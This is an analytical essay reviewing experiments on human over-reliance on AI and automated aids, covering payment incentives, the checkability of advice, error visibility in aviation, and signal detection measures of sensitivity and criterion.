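Someone who doubts both the AI and their own judgement might prefer not to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI advice makes people less willing to decline, and whether money makes them more willing. Across five experiments, 3,132 participants were all asked the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They could always decline to answer. The researchers counted blank replies and random typing as declining, but not hesitant guesses.

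They chose these questions and an AI model called Step 3.5 Flash because the model nearly always got the questions wrong. Some stronger models often answered most of them correctly.

In the first experiment, 314 people either worked alone or could ask the AI about each question. Those without the AI declined to answer 36% of the time, and those with it 6%. The AI failed to respond to about one request in ten, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 310 new people and showed them answers saved from the first round. The rates were then 44% without the AI and 3% with it.

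The other three experiments added payments for half of the participants, who earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. In Study 2 (812 people), the payment rule was explained once, at the start, and people rated their confidence after each answer. Study 3 (843 people) repeated the rule at every question and dropped the confidence ratings, in case they had encouraged guessing. Study 4 (853 people) was like Study 3, except that the AI's answer appeared automatically.

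| Share of questions | No AI, no pay | No AI, pay | AI, no pay | AI, pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, declined | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| Study 3, declined | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Study 4, declined | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |
| Study 2, correct | 28% | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| Study 3, correct | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| Study 4, correct | 27% | 27% | 7% | 14% |

The money made people use the AI a little less. Out of six questions, they asked for its advice on 4.93 instead of 5.44 in Study 2, and on 4.53 instead of 5.27 in Study 3. They also got more answers right when the AI was available. (One sentence in the paper says that this happened when it was unavailable, but the tables show the opposite.)

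Some of the extra correct answers seem to have come from people's own memory. Two of the AI's 18 saved answers contained something the researchers accepted as correct: a green turtle, and a football team in white, though with the wrong trim. Someone who always copied the AI would therefore have scored about 11% on average, close to what unpaid participants with the AI scored. The paid participants' 14% to 17% must have come partly from somewhere else. They might have searched the internet, which Marcoccia and colleagues did not record. But if many people had searched because of the money, those without the AI should also have scored higher when paid, and in Studies 3 and 4 they did not. It is more likely that some people with the AI knew, or half knew, the right answer and were more willing to give it when paid.

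### Did money weaken the AI's effect?

Marcoccia and colleagues expected pay to increase "I don't know" answers less when the AI was available. None of the three experiments showed this. In Study 3, the AI lowered the share of "I don't know" answers by 30 percentage points without pay and by 33 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The comparison looks different in proportions than in percentage points. In Study 3, without pay, the AI eliminated about 95% of the "I don't know" answers that people would otherwise have given. With pay, it eliminated about 81%. The figures for Study 4 are 97% and 82%, while in Study 2 they are about 92% either way. Reminding people of the money at every question may therefore have weakened the AI's effect somewhat, though most of the effect remained on either measure. The researchers had committed in advance to testing the difference in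 percentage points, which is a good reason to give that result more weight.

It was also expensive. With equal rewards and penalties, answering pays only if the answer is more likely right than wrong. Paid participants with the AI in Study 3 gave correct answers to 16% of the questions and wrong answers to about 76%, so by the payment rule they lost an average of

6 × 10 × (0.76 − 0.16) = 36 cents

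Those without the AI lost about 3 cents. Anyone who declined all six questions would have lost nothing.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation because the advice was almost always wrong, but the participants didn't know that. They never learned whether an answer was correct, and in most people's experience, AI gets simple factual questions right. If they believed the AI was right 80% of the time, answering was a good bet given what they knew. In Study 2, unpaid participants rated their confidence at an average of 75.9 out of 100 with the AI and 29.6 without it, which suggests that many did believe this. The result shows that people trusted a source they had no reason to trust on this subject, which is worrying, but it doesn't show that they disregarded their own interests.

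### Over-reliance as a choice

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, had earlier given a reason to expect money to reduce over-reliance. They treated over-reliance as a choice, whereas other researchers had suggested that it came from cognitive biases or misplaced trust. A person can rely on the AI, which takes no effort, or engage with the task by solving it alone or verifying the AI's answer. Engaging takes time and mental effort but improves the chance of being right. People should therefore over-rely less if checking becomes easier or a right answer becomes more valuable, much as in the rule for when a check is worth making.

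The experiments used mazes. Participants had to say which of four exits a path led to, and an AI suggested one. In most of the experiments, the AI was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route passed through a wall, so anyone who followed the line carefully could find the error.

Three experiments varied how hard it was to check an AI's suggestions for solving a maze. People who saw only the suggested exit followed more wrong suggestions in medium-sized mazes than in small ones. Drawing the suggested route reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which were hard to solve unaided, but made no clear difference in the others. Written directions ("left, up, right") did not help, presumably because following them took as much effort as solving the maze. In another version, the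 line showing the route turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it followed a wrong suggestion.

In the payment experiment, which used the largest mazes, 114 people each did half of the mazes for 1 cent per correct answer and half for 50 cents, in separate blocks. They accepted fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions when paid 50 cents. The published difference is a model coefficient of 0.93 (95% interval 0.41 to 1.46), which appears to be in log-odds. If so, the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were about 2.5 times (e^0.93) as high for 1 cent as for 50 cents. Someone who accepted half of the wrong suggestions for 1 cent would then accept about 28% for 50 cents.

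In the same experiment, drawing the route made the check easier and had a much larger effect than multiplying the pay by 50. The coefficient for drawing the route was 2.47, which would take the same person from 50% to about 8%.

The payment result has some weaknesses. Each person seems to have seen only about four wrong suggestions, two at each rate of pay. Vasconcelos and colleagues also did not report how much good advice people rejected, so the higher pay might have made people more suspicious of all suggestions. This is less of a concern with mazes than with film trivia, because a person who traces the correct route can see that it is correct. But the researchers chose mazes after ending two earlier studies that used a reading task, in which the effects had looked small, and the result may depend on using a task where people can check for certain whether an answer is right.

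Their last experiment supports the idea that people weigh effort against reward. In it, 76 people could either find a maze's exit with only the AI's suggestion and earn 100 credits, or see its explanation as well and earn less. They gave up about 17 more credits for the explanation in medium-sized mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a drawn route than for written directions.

### Could participants check the answer?

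The experiments may have had different results because they differed in what people could do to be more careful. Higher stakes might help when people can check the AI's answer, because they are then more likely to check it. If people can't check, higher stakes might make them rely more on the AI because it seems safer than their own guess.

A formula from Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, helps to show when this would make sense. A person can accept the AI's answer or work out their own. Let P(AI) be the chance that the AI is right, P(own) the chance that the person would be right, λ the cost of the effort, γ the reward for a correct answer and β the penalty for a wrong one. Accepting is the better choice when

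P(AI) ≥ P(own) − λ / (γ + β)

The last term lowers the threshold because accepting the AI's answer saves effort. Suppose the AI is right 70% of the time, the person would be right 85% of the time, and the effort is worth 1 cent. If γ + β is 5 cents, the threshold is 0.85 − 0.20 = 65%, and it makes sense to accept the AI's answer even though it is less accurate. If γ + β is 50 cents, the threshold is 83%, and the person should do the work. Raising the stakes reduces the influence of saved effort, as in the maze experiment.

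Holstein and colleagues assume that people always want to avoid effort. Under that assumption, higher stakes can never make a person rely on the AI more, so the formula doesn't predict Johnson's result. But some people like solving things for themselves, and a few of the maze participants described the task as enjoyable. For these people, λ is negative. Suppose λ is −1 cent and the person would be right only 60% of the time without the AI. If γ + β is 5 cents, the threshold is 0.60 + 0.20 = 80%, so the person ignores an AI that is right 70% of the time. If γ + β is 50 cents, the threshold is 62%, so the person follows the same AI.

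The proposal can make sense if people have some reason to ignore the AI when little is at stake. Higher stakes favour doing the work if checking raises P(own), the chance that a person's own answer is right, above P(AI), the chance that the AI's answer is right. If people can't check, P(own) stays low and higher stakes favour following the AI more often, which may even be wise. Johnson's AI was right in 70% of cases, so a participant who expected to do worse alone would have gained by always copying it, even though this meant over-relying on it in all 12 cases it got wrong. If this is what happened, the raised-stakes group should also have rejected less of the good advice.

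In an experiment with 450 people, Shaw and Nave paid half of them 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer to a reasoning puzzle. This group was also told after each answer whether it was right. When they consulted the AI and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the other group. They also followed correct advice slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they had not simply become more suspicious of the AI.

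| Experiments | What raised the stakes | How participants could check | Wrong advice when stakes were higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | 50 cents per maze instead of 1 | By tracing the route | Followed less |
| Shaw and Nave | Pay, with feedback | By working through the puzzle | Followed less |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | 10 cents won or lost | From memory, or by searching elsewhere | Apparently followed less |
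| Johnson | A deadly disease and a larger bonus | By looking at the creature again | Followed more |

The results of the maze and puzzle experiments fit the first half of the proposal. The maze experiment gives clearer evidence about the effect of pay, because Shaw and Nave combined pay with feedback in the puzzle experiment. The feedback alone could have taught people that the AI was unreliable.

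The results for the film questions fit the proposal badly. A person who has forgotten the colour of a turtle can't work it out by thinking harder, so the proposal predicts that money would make people turn to the AI more. Instead they asked for its advice less often. Some of them may have remembered the film and so been able to check, but testing the proposal would then require a measure of who could check, which the experiments did not include. The chance to decline doesn't explain the result either, because in Study 2 people asked the AI less without declining noticeably more.

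Only Johnson's experiment shows people following the AI more when the stakes were higher, and they may have been able to check its advice. In the group with ordinary stakes, people who took longer were better at rejecting wrong advice, which suggests that a careful look at the creature could reveal the error. If so, the proposal predicts that higher stakes would help. The proposal could still be right if the raised-stakes group felt too anxious to use what they saw, but that would explain the result by pressure instead.

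The idea that higher stakes push people towards an AI they can't check therefore rests on one small experiment that may not be an example of it. A direct test would vary the stakes and whether people can check the AI in the same experiment, and none of these studies did that. The maze payment experiment came closest, since it varied the pay and whether people saw the AI's route. But Vasconcelos and colleagues analysed the two separately, so their published results do not show whether the extra pay helped more when checking was easier. Participants who did not see the route could also still check the AI by solving the maze. A full test would need a group who could not see the maze, or saw too little of it to find the exit.

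A study should also record what people do before they answer, because a person who rejects a wrong answer may have checked it or just disliked the AI. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) distinguish doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it, which studies of AI advice tend to treat as one. Nearly all the studies they reviewed measured reliance, but few measured doubting or checking.

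### What a bonus leaves out

Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* quotes Vasconcelos describing the maze payments as a way of "raising the stakes". The paper itself, however, calls the mazes a low-stakes task and leaves open whether the results extend to decisions with more serious consequences.

The amounts are one problem, since 50 cents matters little to anyone. But even a much larger bonus would differ from a danger to somebody else. A participant who misses an error loses only their own bonus, and may decide that it isn't worth the effort of checking. A doctor who overlooks a wrong dose exposes a patient who had no say, and may feel guilt or fear blame. Those feelings could make the doctor check more carefully. They could also make the doctor follow the computer's advice as protection against blame, as the auditors in Gomaa's experiment seem to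 have done when they faced a risk of being sued.

Bonuses also tend to treat all mistakes alike. In the film experiments, every wrong answer cost 10 cents, but in medicine or aviation, one mistake may be a hundred times worse than another. Someone maximizing such a bonus would give up one correct answer about a lethal dose to get two right about skin creams. Paying for accuracy therefore encourages people to be right as often as possible, which is not the same as being cautious.

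People also respond to the exact terms of a payment. Holstein and colleagues asked 180 people to identify distorted photographs with an AI's help, and paid some of them a fixed bonus for correct answers that they worked out themselves. The bonus cut the share of answers taken straight from the AI from 50.5% to 13.0%, but many people chose to "solve" the photograph themselves and then gave the AI's answer anyway. The rate of such matching answers was 45.4% with the fixed bonus and 17.3% without it. Some of these must have been honest agreement, but several participants admitted that they did it for the money. Accuracy fell slightly with the fixed bonus, from 64.3% to 63.2%. A bonus that applied only when the AI was unsure worked better, raising accuracy to 65.3%. A nurse who is afraid of harming a patient has no similar reward to gain by pretending to work out the answer.

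Most of these experiments also kept the stakes the same for each person throughout the session. Any extra care may therefore have applied to every item, as it may have among the pilots who felt accountable, rather than to the most dangerous items in particular. The maze experiment is a partial exception, because everyone knew which mazes were worth 50 cents and did better on those. It shows that people can put more effort into the items that matter more to them.

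Nobody seems to have run the same comparison with safety. Blanchard and colleagues found no study that gave participants both riskier and less risky topics and compared how closely they examined the AI's answers on each. Some studies used only medical questions, so they had no harmless questions for comparison.

Researchers could get closer to real harm without endangering anyone. For example, a participant's mistakes could reduce another participant's payment or a donation to a hospital, and mistakes on some answers could lose much more money than mistakes on others. The participant making the mistakes would lose nothing either way, so any extra care over the answers where mistakes lose more money would have to come from concern for someone else.

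## Why the results differ: danger, visibility and willingness to reject advice

The experiments with pilots, students, doctors and online participants seem inconsistent on whether danger helps people catch errors. Much of the inconsistency comes from differences in what the researchers varied and in how people learned that the aid might be wrong. In the table, "had to find the conflict" means that people had to look for the evidence against the aid themselves.

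| Study | Who decided | What differed | Had to find the conflict? | Could check? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosier and colleagues | Airline pilots | Event importance | Yes | Yes, on other instruments | Did better on important events, but nearly all obeyed a false fire warning |
| Skitka, airplane | Students | Safety consequence | No | Nothing left to check | No effect |
| Skitka, car and reactor | Students | Safety consequence | No | Nothing left to check | Shifted towards the safer course, whichever source recommended it |
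| Goddard | Family doctors | Harm not compared | No, they had already prescribed | From their own knowledge | No comparison by harm |
| Lyell and colleagues | Medical students | Harm not compared | Yes | Yes, in a drug reference | No comparison by harm |
| Festor and colleagues | Intensive-care doctors | Safety consequence, along with how extreme the dose was | No, they had already chosen a dose | Yes, on the chart and monitor | Stopped far more dangerous doses than safe ones |
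| Vasconcelos and colleagues; Shaw and Nave | Online participants | Personal stakes | Yes | Yes, by working it out | Followed less wrong advice when more was at stake |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | Online participants | Personal stakes | Yes | From memory, or by searching | Apparently followed less |
| Johnson | Online participants | Personal stakes | Yes | Probably, by looking again | Followed more |

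None of these studies both varied the safety harm at stake and left people to find the conflict themselves. The conflict was already in plain view in the studies that varied harm, while those that made people search for it either varied the money at stake or compared events that also differed in other ways. The pilots' better performance on important events is the only result in the table that links importance to finding problems, and it could have come from the instruments.

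### Large errors are easier to see

A 3,000-foot altitude error is more dangerous than a 100-foot one, but it is also easier to notice, so a pilot who paid no attention to danger would probably still catch the larger error and miss the smaller one.

Researchers noticed the effect of an error's size long before they studied automation bias. Gawron (2019), in *Is Something Wrong?*, reviews decades of work on failure detection, including a 1965 study by Miller of people doing a laboratory tracking task with a control that suddenly changed its behaviour. They quickly noticed when the control became more sensitive or started to work in reverse. Miller suggested they did so because these failures soon produced large errors if nobody corrected them. In a later study by Miller and Elkind, however, detection times for the same kinds of failure varied a lot. Nobody could get hurt in the 1965 task,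 so concern for safety is not needed to explain the quick detection.

In 1977, Gai and Curry had two pilots watch simulated automatic landings in which an instrument sometimes failed. Here too, the pilots detected larger failures sooner. They also detected errors in the glide slope indicator, which shows whether the aircraft is above or below its proper descent path, faster than errors in the airspeed indicator. The study had only two pilots, but the difference between the instruments illustrates that an error's visibility also depends on where it appears.

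Gai and Curry (1975), in *Failure detection by pilots during automatic landing*, had already proposed a model of how this works. The pilot compares each reading with what it should be, adds up the differences over time, and decides that something has failed once the total is large enough. The model subtracts a fixed amount at each step, which keeps ordinary wobbles from adding up to a false alarm. In a much simplified version, where m is the deviation noticed each second, b the amount subtracted and T the total needed, the time to detection is

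t = T / (m − b)

If T is 12 and b is 1, the pilot detects a deviation of 2 in 12 seconds and a deviation of 4 in 4 seconds, and never detects a deviation below 1. Danger could still matter in this model. A pilot might need a smaller total before acting on a dangerous failure, or might look at an important instrument more often and so get a clearer reading. But the model predicts that pilots detect large failures quickly even if neither happens.

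The size of an error does not always match its danger. In *Pilot Failure Detection Performance with Three Levels of Fault Warning Information* (Vreuls, Barnebey and colleagues, 1968), 18 airline pilots flew 702 approaches in a Boeing simulator. On many approaches, the autopilot failed close to the ground, either making the aircraft drift slowly off course or no longer correcting its path. The pilots missed 5 of 216 failures of the first kind and 39 of 216 of the second.

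The dead autopilot was harder to notice than the drift, which arguably made it more dangerous. Without added warning equipment, pilots took an average of 15.7 seconds to respond to it, compared with 7.2 seconds for the drift. By then the aircraft had descended 146 feet instead of 68. It was already descending to land, so the extra height lost mostly reflects the delay, but the failures began no higher than 450 feet, which left little height to spare. If danger drew pilots' attention, they should not have been slower to notice this failure.

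### Alarms and routine checks

Designers tend to give dangerous failures an alarm, which makes them even more visible. In the experiment by Vreuls and colleagues, pilots missed 21 of 72 dead-autopilot failures without a warning panel and 2 of 72 with a panel that named the failed system, though the failure was equally dangerous in both cases. Practice may have contributed, because every pilot flew without the warnings first. The pilots also soon learned to expect a failure on every approach, so they would probably miss more in ordinary flying.

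Training has a similar effect. Alexander (1998), in *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain*, analysed reports of aviation incidents to find out how errors were detected. When pilots had forgotten to do something, the omission was mostly discovered by chance during a routine check of the aircraft's settings and performance. These were the crews' own errors, but a routine check can also reveal the automation's. If an airline's checklist includes altitude but not some minor setting, its pilots will catch more altitude errors, even when they are distracted.

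The checklist includes altitude because altitude errors are dangerous, and for a passenger that may be all that matters. But the concern for safety came from whoever wrote the checklist. Someone without a checklist, such as a doctor using a new AI system, can't count on noticing an error just because it is dangerous.

There is some evidence that a threat can improve detection when the signal stays the same. Gawron notes that in vigilance research, people detected more signals under the threat of an electric shock, which would hurt only the person watching. Stimulants and loud noise also improved detection, so the threat may have worked by keeping people awake.

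### Better judgement or more suspicion?

A person who rejects more wrong advice may have become better at recognising it, or may be rejecting more advice of every kind. Signal detection theory distinguishes these possibilities. It assumes that each recommendation arouses some degree of suspicion, and that the person rejects any recommendation above a certain level. Wrong advice arouses more suspicion on average, but some right advice looks more suspicious than some wrong advice.

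The person's sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion is the level at which the person starts to reject advice. Raees and Papangelis's review also uses a two-part definition of appropriate reliance, in which a person tells right advice from wrong and acts on the difference.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which concerns tests of how well people work with AI, gives the standard formulas. If H is the share of wrong advice a person rejects and F is the share of right advice the person rejects, then

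d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into standard deviations, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A positive c means that the person is reluctant to reject advice, and a negative c means that the person rejects it readily.

The best criterion depends on how common wrong advice is and on what each mistake costs:

β = [P(right) / P(wrong)] × [C(false alarm) / C(miss)]

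A person should reject a recommendation when their degree of suspicion is at least β times as likely when the advice is wrong as when it is right. This is the threshold from the reactor scenario in another form, with losses measured in the same way.

Suppose that 6% of the advice is wrong, d′ is 1.5, and the two mistakes are equally costly. Then β is 0.94 / 0.06 = 15.7. If suspicion follows a bell curve with the same spread for both kinds of advice, the best cutoff lies

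d′/2 + ln(β)/d′ = 0.75 + 1.83 = 2.58

standard deviations above the average for right advice. Only 0.5% of right advice looks that suspicious. The average for wrong advice is 1.5, so the cutoff is 1.08 above it, and 14% of wrong advice exceeds it. The table compares this case with two others, for 1,000 recommendations of which 60 are wrong.

| Sensitivity and costs | Wrong advice caught | Right advice rejected |
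|---|---|---|
| d′ = 1.5, equal costs | 14% (8 of 60) | 0.5% (5 of 940) |
| d′ = 1.5, a miss costs 20 times as much | 82% (49 of 60) | 28% (262 of 940) |
| d′ = 3, equal costs | 72% (43 of 60) | 0.8% (7 of 940) |

The third person can tell good recommendations from bad ones. The second is no better at this than the first, and rejects more than five good recommendations for every bad one. But a study that reported only the errors caught would rank the second person above the third.

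The first row also shows that a low catch rate can be reasonable. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* treats over-reliance as using a criterion that is too lenient for the stakes. By that standard, someone who catches 14% of the errors is not over-relying if a miss is no worse than a false alarm, but they are over-relying if it is 20 times worse.

Rejecting a bad recommendation helps only if the person then does something better. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives a formula for this. If p is the chance that the person would be right alone and a is the chance that the AI is right, then the share of correct decisions is

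p × a + p × (1 − a) × H + (1 − p) × a × (1 − F)

If the person is right 70% of the time and the AI is right 94% of the time, the accuracy rates for the three rows are 94%, 90% and 97%. The person in the second row would be right more often by copying the AI every time. The extra suspicion makes sense only if the mistakes it prevents are much worse than the ones it causes.

### What the measures suggest about the experiments

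Some studies reported enough to estimate both quantities. The intensive-care doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe doses and 29% of the safe ones. These rates nearly match the second row of the table and give a d′ of about 1.5, which is low for doses chosen to be extreme. This is probably because some doctors stopped a safe dose when they preferred another.

We can't tell from these figures how much worse the doctors thought it was to accept a dangerous dose than to stop a safe one, because nobody recorded what share of the recommendations they assumed were unsafe. The actual share was a third. If the doctors had known that and set the best criterion, their choices would imply that they considered accepting a dangerous dose about 2.7 times as bad. If they had assumed that only 6% were unsafe, the same choices would imply about 21 times.

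In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, people with pay and feedback had a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.2, compared with 0.3 for the other group, while the criterion differed much less. These estimates are rough because they come from group totals, which tend to understate d′ when some people are much more suspicious than others.

*Transparent systems, opaque results* describes an experiment in which an automated aid recommended one of two manoeuvres. People followed its advice 75.3% of the time when it was right and 56.6% of the time when it was wrong. They could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but not very well (d′ of about 0.5).

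A warning light had a different effect on the pilots in the 1968 simulator. Vreuls and colleagues gave them a caution light that came on when something had failed but did not identify what. With the light, pilots missed 16 of 72 dead-autopilot failures instead of 21, but they reported four such failures that had not happened, instead of two. Vreuls and colleagues suspected that the pilots were guessing more, which would be a change of criterion. With the full panel, misses fell to two and false reports to one, which is consistent with improved sensitivity. There were far too few false reports to prove any of this, but comparing misses with false reports can help distinguish the two explanations.

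Danger could raise d′ by prompting a doctor to open the chart and read it, which gives the doctor more evidence. If danger only makes the doctor nervous, the criterion for rejecting a dose falls, and the doctor stops more good doses as well as more bad ones. Greater visibility raises d′ even if the doctor does nothing differently.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

To separate the effects of danger and visibility, researchers could extend the simulator test in which pilots encounter the same wrong altitude in airspace they know to be busy or empty. Pilots would have to open a page to see the altitude the flight computer had loaded. On half of the flights in each kind of airspace, the page would show that altitude in large figures next to the instruction. On the other half, pilots would have to read it from a small dial and remember the instruction.

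The computer would have to be wrong equally often in all four combinations. Otherwise pilots might check more in busy airspace because they had learned that the computer was less reliable there. The simulator would record which pages they opened and for how long. It should also pause occasionally for pilots to report what the page had displayed, because people can open the evidence without taking it in, as half of the misled students did in the experiment by Manzey and colleagues.

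The possible effects of danger would then look different:

| If busy airspace makes pilots | Pages opened | Errors caught | Right altitudes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No more careful | Same | Same | Same |
| Readier to reject | Same | More | More |
| Check more, and read what they find | More | More | Same or fewer |
| Check more, without taking it in | More | Same | Same |

If pilots caught more errors only when the figures were large, that would suggest that visibility explains the difference. A comparison with pilots who had no flight computer would show whether danger reduced the harm done by the computer or just made all pilots better at tasks involving altitude.

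The main difficulty is that each pilot encounters too few errors. A pilot who receives 200 instructions, 6% of them loaded wrongly, encounters 12 errors, or three in each combination. Many pilots would catch all three or none, and the formula for d′ then gives an infinite value. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number caught and 1 to the number of errors, so three out of three counts as 3.5 / 4, or 88%. Raising the error rate would be a simpler solution, but people might treat an aid that was wrong a third of the time quite differently.

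If danger raised the share of errors caught from 60% to 70%, the researchers would need about 350 errors in each kind of airspace to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That would take about 60 pilots if we treat the errors as independent, and several times as many to test whether the effect of danger depended on visibility. Such an experiment would be large for this field but not impossible, especially with students in place of pilots.

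An earlier paper, *Toward the Measurement of Attention as a Function of Risk and Risk Preference in Man-Machine Systems*, presents a way to measure how often an operator looks at something, depending on the penalty for looking, the penalty for losing control and the operator's willingness to take risks. It also compares what operators did with two models of what they should have done. This comes close to the checking half of the experiment, but the full experiment would also need an aid that gave wrong advice and displays that made the error easier or harder to see.

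*Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance on an Automated Aid* (Sanchez, 2006) recorded reliance moment by moment. People drove a simulated farm vehicle with an imperfect collision-avoidance system, and Sanchez counted each press of the space bar as a sign that they were not relying on it. He varied whether the system missed obstacles or gave false alarms, and when in the session these errors occurred, but not how much harm a collision would do. Drivers in a new version could be told either that the obstacles were hay bales or that they were farm workers, with everything else kept the same.

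### Does it matter if people miss harmless errors?

If people did catch more of the dangerous errors, the rest might seem unimportant. Ignoring minor items is sensible under the rule for when a check is worth making, and someone else may catch the error later. Alexander found that air traffic control usually had to step in when pilots forgot an action or formed a wrong plan, although incident reports leave out the many slips that pilots correct before anything reportable happens.

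An error can look minor when it occurs and do its harm later, which weakens this argument. Flight Safety Foundation (2010) describes how, when a controller changes the runway late and the pilots reprogram the flight computer, the change can delete the altitude limits for points along the route without the pilots noticing. Nothing is wrong with the aircraft's path at that moment, but some minutes later it crosses one of those points at the wrong altitude.

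The rule can include such delayed effects. In the earlier example, with an aid that was wrong 6% of the time, a check was worth making if the possible loss was above about 18.5, and a minor item had a loss of 10. If one such error in 50 goes on to cause a loss of 1,000, the average loss is

10 + (1/50 × 1,000) = 30

and the minor item is worth checking after all. The pilot has to know about the one in 50, however, and rare delayed effects are hard to learn from experience.

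Harmless errors are also useful warnings, because the fault that loads a wrong frequency may later load a wrong altitude. Among the students in Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, those who had already seen the aid fail were much less likely to accept its final wrong diagnosis. People who miss the harmless errors don't get this warning, and may think the aid is better than it is. An aid that is wrong 6% of the time will seem to be wrong 2% of the time to a user who notices only a third of its errors. The loss that seems to justify a check then rises from 18.5 to about 56. People don't always overrate an aid, since the students in Skitka's first experiment thought theirs was worse than it was.

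There is also some reason to doubt that people economise sensibly on checking. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates how operators should divide their looks between several tasks in a flight simulation, one of which is automated. Applied to earlier data, the model showed that people with constantly reliable automation monitored it in a way that incurred higher penalties. This suggests that some of their neglect was not a sensible saving of effort. But that conclusion depends on the penalties the model assigns. Its best pattern of looks was the same however reliable the automation was, whereas under the simple rule for checks, a more reliable aid needs fewer of them.

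An error seems safest to ignore when it will soon become obvious and has no lasting effects, as is usually the case with a wrong radio frequency. A wrong body weight in a patient's record is less safe to ignore, even if today's drug has the same dose for everyone, because another doctor may use that weight next week to calculate the dose of a drug that can kill.
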